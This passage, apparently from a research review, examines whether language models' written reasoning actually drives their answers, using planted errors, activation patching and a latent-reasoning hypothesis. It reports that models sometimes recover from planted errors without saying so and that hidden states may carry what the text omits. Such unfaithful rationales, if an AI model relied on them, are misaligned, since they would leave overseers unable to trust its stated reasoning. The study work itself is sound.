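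An experimenter who tested the same model and inserted sentence only on confident cases would report a smaller effect. That would not show that the rationale mattered less in those cases, because the earlier text may have produced the confidence. The average probability of the final move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the rationale to 0.92 in the last quarter. When Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with part of the rationale from another, the move that matched the rationale had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the grid.

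Even the 100 per cent result doesn't show that the model follows steps, since the inserted sentence names a move. Patching had a much smaller effect than changing the text. Replacing the hidden states of the last 12 tokens of the rationale produced the donor's move in 20.8 per cent of cases at the best layer. That matches 5 out of 24, so the sample may have been very small. The model could also still attend to everything before those tokens, which was left unchanged. Someone who saw only the patching result could easily have concluded that the rationale doesn't affect the answer.

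### Ignored or rejected

When a model recovers from a planted error, its continuation may show whether it noticed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* sorts 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B, all on questions that the model had first answered correctly:

| Questions | Recovered without comment | Corrected the error openly | Carried the error to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
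| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Only the last column of the table is stable. A language model did most of the sorting, and it put between 4 and 89 per cent of the recoveries in the first column, depending on which of four sets of instructions it was given. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 97 per cent of a sample, and they found fewer open corrections than the table shows. People therefore need to check any claim that a model ignored its rationale. Even a silent recovery doesn't prove that the model ignored the error, because its hidden states may have encoded the error.

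The size of the effect also depends on how difficult the problem is. Changing a number or an operation led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school arithmetic and 64.5 per cent on harder, multi-step arithmetic. A small effect on easy problems is therefore very weak evidence about the effect on hard ones.

### The view that reasoning is mainly latent

Some researchers would expect small effects in ordinary use. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that a model reasons mainly through a sequence of hidden states, and that the written rationale reflects only part of this process. Wang compares this view with two others. In one, the model reasons through the text itself. In the other, a longer response helps mostly by giving the model more computation.

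Wang proposes separating these explanations by changing the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation independently. The first two changes each need a control of the same size that leaves out the relevant content. If changing the text moves the answer more than its control does, that supports the text view. A similar result for hidden states supports the latent view. If extra computation alone produces most of the gains, neither the text nor any particular hidden states explain those gains.

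Wang then compared the best method of each type at equal computing cost, using three models:

| Task | Best type of method | Lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | Changing hidden states | 1.9 points |
| Questions that need several documents | Structured text | 2.3 points |
| Harder mathematics | Extra computation | 3.4 points |
| Programming | No clear winner | 0.6 points |

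On school arithmetic, Wang also removed the part of the hidden states that seemed to carry the solution, which lowered the score by 8.6 points more than a control edit did. Patching that part into failed attempts raised the score by 6.3 points more than a control did. Scores were 4.9 points higher when the states were kept and the text was corrupted than when the text was kept and the states were corrupted. On the questions about several documents, keeping the text gave the higher score, by 1.9 points.

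Okcu and colleagues provide some support for the latent view. In 753 decisions where the rationale clearly announced a move, the model's forced choice had almost always settled before the announcement, typically by about 520 tokens. But the model made that choice after reading everything written so far. The choice settled before the text first mentioned a possible move in only 37 per cent of all decisions. Most of the sentences before that mention described the grid, and the model could have used those descriptions to choose.

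The contrast between text and hidden states is also less sharp than Wang's hypotheses suggest. Text can affect an answer only by changing hidden states, so evidence that hidden states matter doesn't rule out that the text matters too. The 1.9-point lead shows which method improves accuracy most, but it doesn't show how the model normally reaches its answer.

The choice of tasks also shaped the results. For the questions about several documents, Wang made a written retrieval plan a condition of success, so it is not surprising that the text had more influence there. In the ordinary version of Wang's artificial tasks, the intermediate results stay hidden. Among the standard tests, the ordinary task was school arithmetic, where Gemma almost always recovered from planted errors, so the latent view may mostly describe problems that a model finds easy. Wang accepts that the latent view doesn't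 hold for every task, and would give it up as a default if well-matched tests repeatedly found that changes to the text had more influence than changes to hidden states.

### Reading three results together

An effect size supports firmer conclusions when combined with two other measurements on the same problems. The first column of the table below gives the effect size, which is the share of answers that change when the experimenter patches the whole rationale, minus the share that change with a control patch. The second gives the model's accuracy without a rationale, compared with its accuracy when it writes one. The third gives its usual response when a wrong rationale appears in the text. No combination of these results establishes that a rationale is faithful, because that also requires checking that the rationale mentions what actually influenced the answer.

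| Effect size | Accuracy without the rationale | Response to a wrong rationale | Conclusion supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Falls | Follows it | The model depends on its rationale. If the effect disappears without the stated answer, it may depend only on the last line. |
| Large | Stays the same | Follows it | The rationale can override an answer that the model could reach alone. It is influential but not needed. |
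| Large | Falls | Recovers | The model uses its rationale and can also correct it. The patch may have avoided whatever makes the model reject a wrong text. |
| Large | Stays the same | Recovers | The hidden states at the rationale's positions matter, but perhaps not its words. They may carry information from the question. |
| Small | Falls | Follows it | The patch probably missed the effect. Try other layers, or change every copy of a fact together. |
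| Small | Falls | Recovers | The model benefits from its own rationale and resists wrong ones. Check that the loss isn't due to an unfamiliar format. |
| Small | Stays the same | Follows it | The model doesn't need a rationale here but can be misled by one. The patch probably missed this influence. |
| Small | Stays the same | Corrects it openly | The model reads the rationale and checks it, but doesn't need it for these problems. |
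| Small | Stays the same | Recovers without comment | The rationale is probably decorative on these problems. Harder ones may give a different result. |
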